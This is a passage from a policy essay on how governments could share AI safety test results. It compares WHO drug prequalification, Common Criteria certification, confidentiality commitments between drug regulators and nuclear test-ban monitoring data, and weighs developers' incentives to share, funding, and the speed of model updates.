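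These commitments permit sharing but don't require it, so a small regulator can sign one and still receive very little. But they do solve the legal gateway problem. If Congress wrote a similar rule for the American testing centre, its staff would know which foreign bodies they could send a result to and what commitment to ask for first.

### Data on nuclear tests

Monitoring nuclear tests doesn't require any company's consent. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 monitoring facilities worldwide that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends members the raw data and lists of the events it has identified. Members with large laboratories can analyse the data themselves, and a member with a single seismologist can start from the lists.

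The nuclear test-ban treaty's data centre leaves its members to judge whether an explosion was a nuclear test. Members pay roughly according to their wealth, so a poor country gets the same data as a rich one for far less money. The treaty is still not in force, but the data service works anyway, which suggests that governments can share measurements of a technology before they settle every political dispute about it.

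Members have also widened the permitted use of the data, which the system was built to collect to detect secret bomb tests. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, they agreed to let the organisation send data directly to tsunami warning centres, so permission is already in place when another tsunami occurs.

### The arrangements compared

| | WHO procedure | Common Criteria | Drug regulators' commitments | Test-ban data |
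|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The company, for each product and country | The vendor, by applying for a certificate | The regulator with the information, and the owner for most trade secrets | Member states, by joining |
| What the recipient gets | Full assessment and inspection reports | A certificate and a public report | Whatever the other regulator agrees to send | Raw data and lists of events |
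| Who pays | Donors and companies | Mostly the vendor | Each regulator | Members, roughly by wealth |
| What happens after a breach | Arbitration, and probably less cooperation | Little to leak; the arrangement is not legally binding | National penalties, and probably an end to sharing | No set fine |
| What the recipient decides | Whether to register the product | Whether to buy or use the product | How to use its own legal powers | Whether an event was a nuclear test |

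Penalties for breaching confidence are weak in all four arrangements, which rely more on limiting who can see the material and on each recipient's wish to keep receiving it. This should reassure a small state that can't offer a developer large damages, though it may not reassure the developer.

Paying for the assessments is harder. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* estimates that prequalification costs $30 million to $40 million a year. About half comes from the global health funder Unitaid, a fifth from the Gates Foundation and the remaining 30% from manufacturers' fees. National regulators get the reports free, but they depend on donors who can withdraw. WHO's department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 during a wider funding crisis. Common Criteria avoids relying on donors by charging vendors, but this gives laboratories a reason to please the vendors, so the certification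 body has to check the laboratories' work. An AI scheme could charge developers a fixed fee and let an institute choose the evaluator.

### What a developer gains by consenting

The WHO procedure works because the company wants something from the small state. Suppose a medicine would earn its maker 50,000 a month in one country, and sharing WHO's reports brings registration six months sooner. The company gains 300,000. If there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it 10 million, its expected loss is 100,000, so it should sign the form. (These numbers are invented.)

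An AI developer can often sell its product in the same country without approval. Faster approval is then worth nothing to it, so even a tiny risk of a leak is a reason to refuse to share results. The state could give it a reason to share by buying AI systems only from companies that do. In this example, a contract that brought the developer 200,000 in profit would be enough. The EU can do more because its AI Act makes providing information a condition of selling there. A group of small states could gain some of the same bargaining power by pooling their purchases.

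But control over sales gives a state less power over AI models than over medicines. If Zambia refuses to register a medicine, most Zambians won't take it, but a criminal abroad can still attack a Zambian hospital with an AI model that Zambia doesn't allow to be sold. The state that most needs a warning may also be one where the developer neither has nor wants customers. The reason to share then has to come from elsewhere, such as a law in the developer's own country or an institute that has negotiated the right to brief others.

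The WHO procedure and Common Criteria also mainly share favorable results. WHO's procedure covers only products that it has already prequalified, and Common Criteria certificates go only to products that pass. WHO does send notice of suspensions, but only to regulators that have registered the product or are considering it. A national regulator can wait for a favorable result before it approves a drug, whereas a cyber agency most needs to hear about models that failed.

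### Faster changes and less settled tests

WHO's reports are useful only while the registered product is the same as the one WHO assessed. Drug makers can't change a pill quickly, but Anthropic replaced its AI model Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months. WHO's normal timetable allows 30 days to deliver the reports and 90 for the regulator to decide, so a regulator that took all the time allowed could reach its decision after the model had been replaced. Common Criteria certificates have a similar limitation because each one covers a particular version of a product.

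Officials can check that an open-weight model is the version the evaluator tested more easily than they can make the same check on a medicine, because they can compare the two files' digital fingerprints. If a model runs on the developer's computers, they have to trust the developer not to have changed it. WHO's rule on reporting changes would help, but its 30-day grace period is too long when an update could weaken the safeguards immediately.

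AI testing is also less standardized than drug regulation. Drug companies submit their evidence in a common format, and inspectors check factories against written standards of good manufacturing practice. Network members have not agreed on a report template, and their joint tests produced different scores for the same model. AI institutes could be as cautious as the Common Criteria governments and promise to accept each other's results only for tests with an agreed method, such as a fixed set of questions with checked answers. They could still exchange results from tests of AI agents, but each institute would decide case by case how far to rely on them.

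For sharing warnings, nuclear test-ban monitoring may be a better model than medicines regulation. An AI institute couldn't copy the whole monitoring system, because it has no sensors that can detect an unreleased model inside a company. But several governments could pay one institute to run the same tests on every important open-weight release and send each government the raw scores, including bad results, with a short note on what had changed since the previous release.
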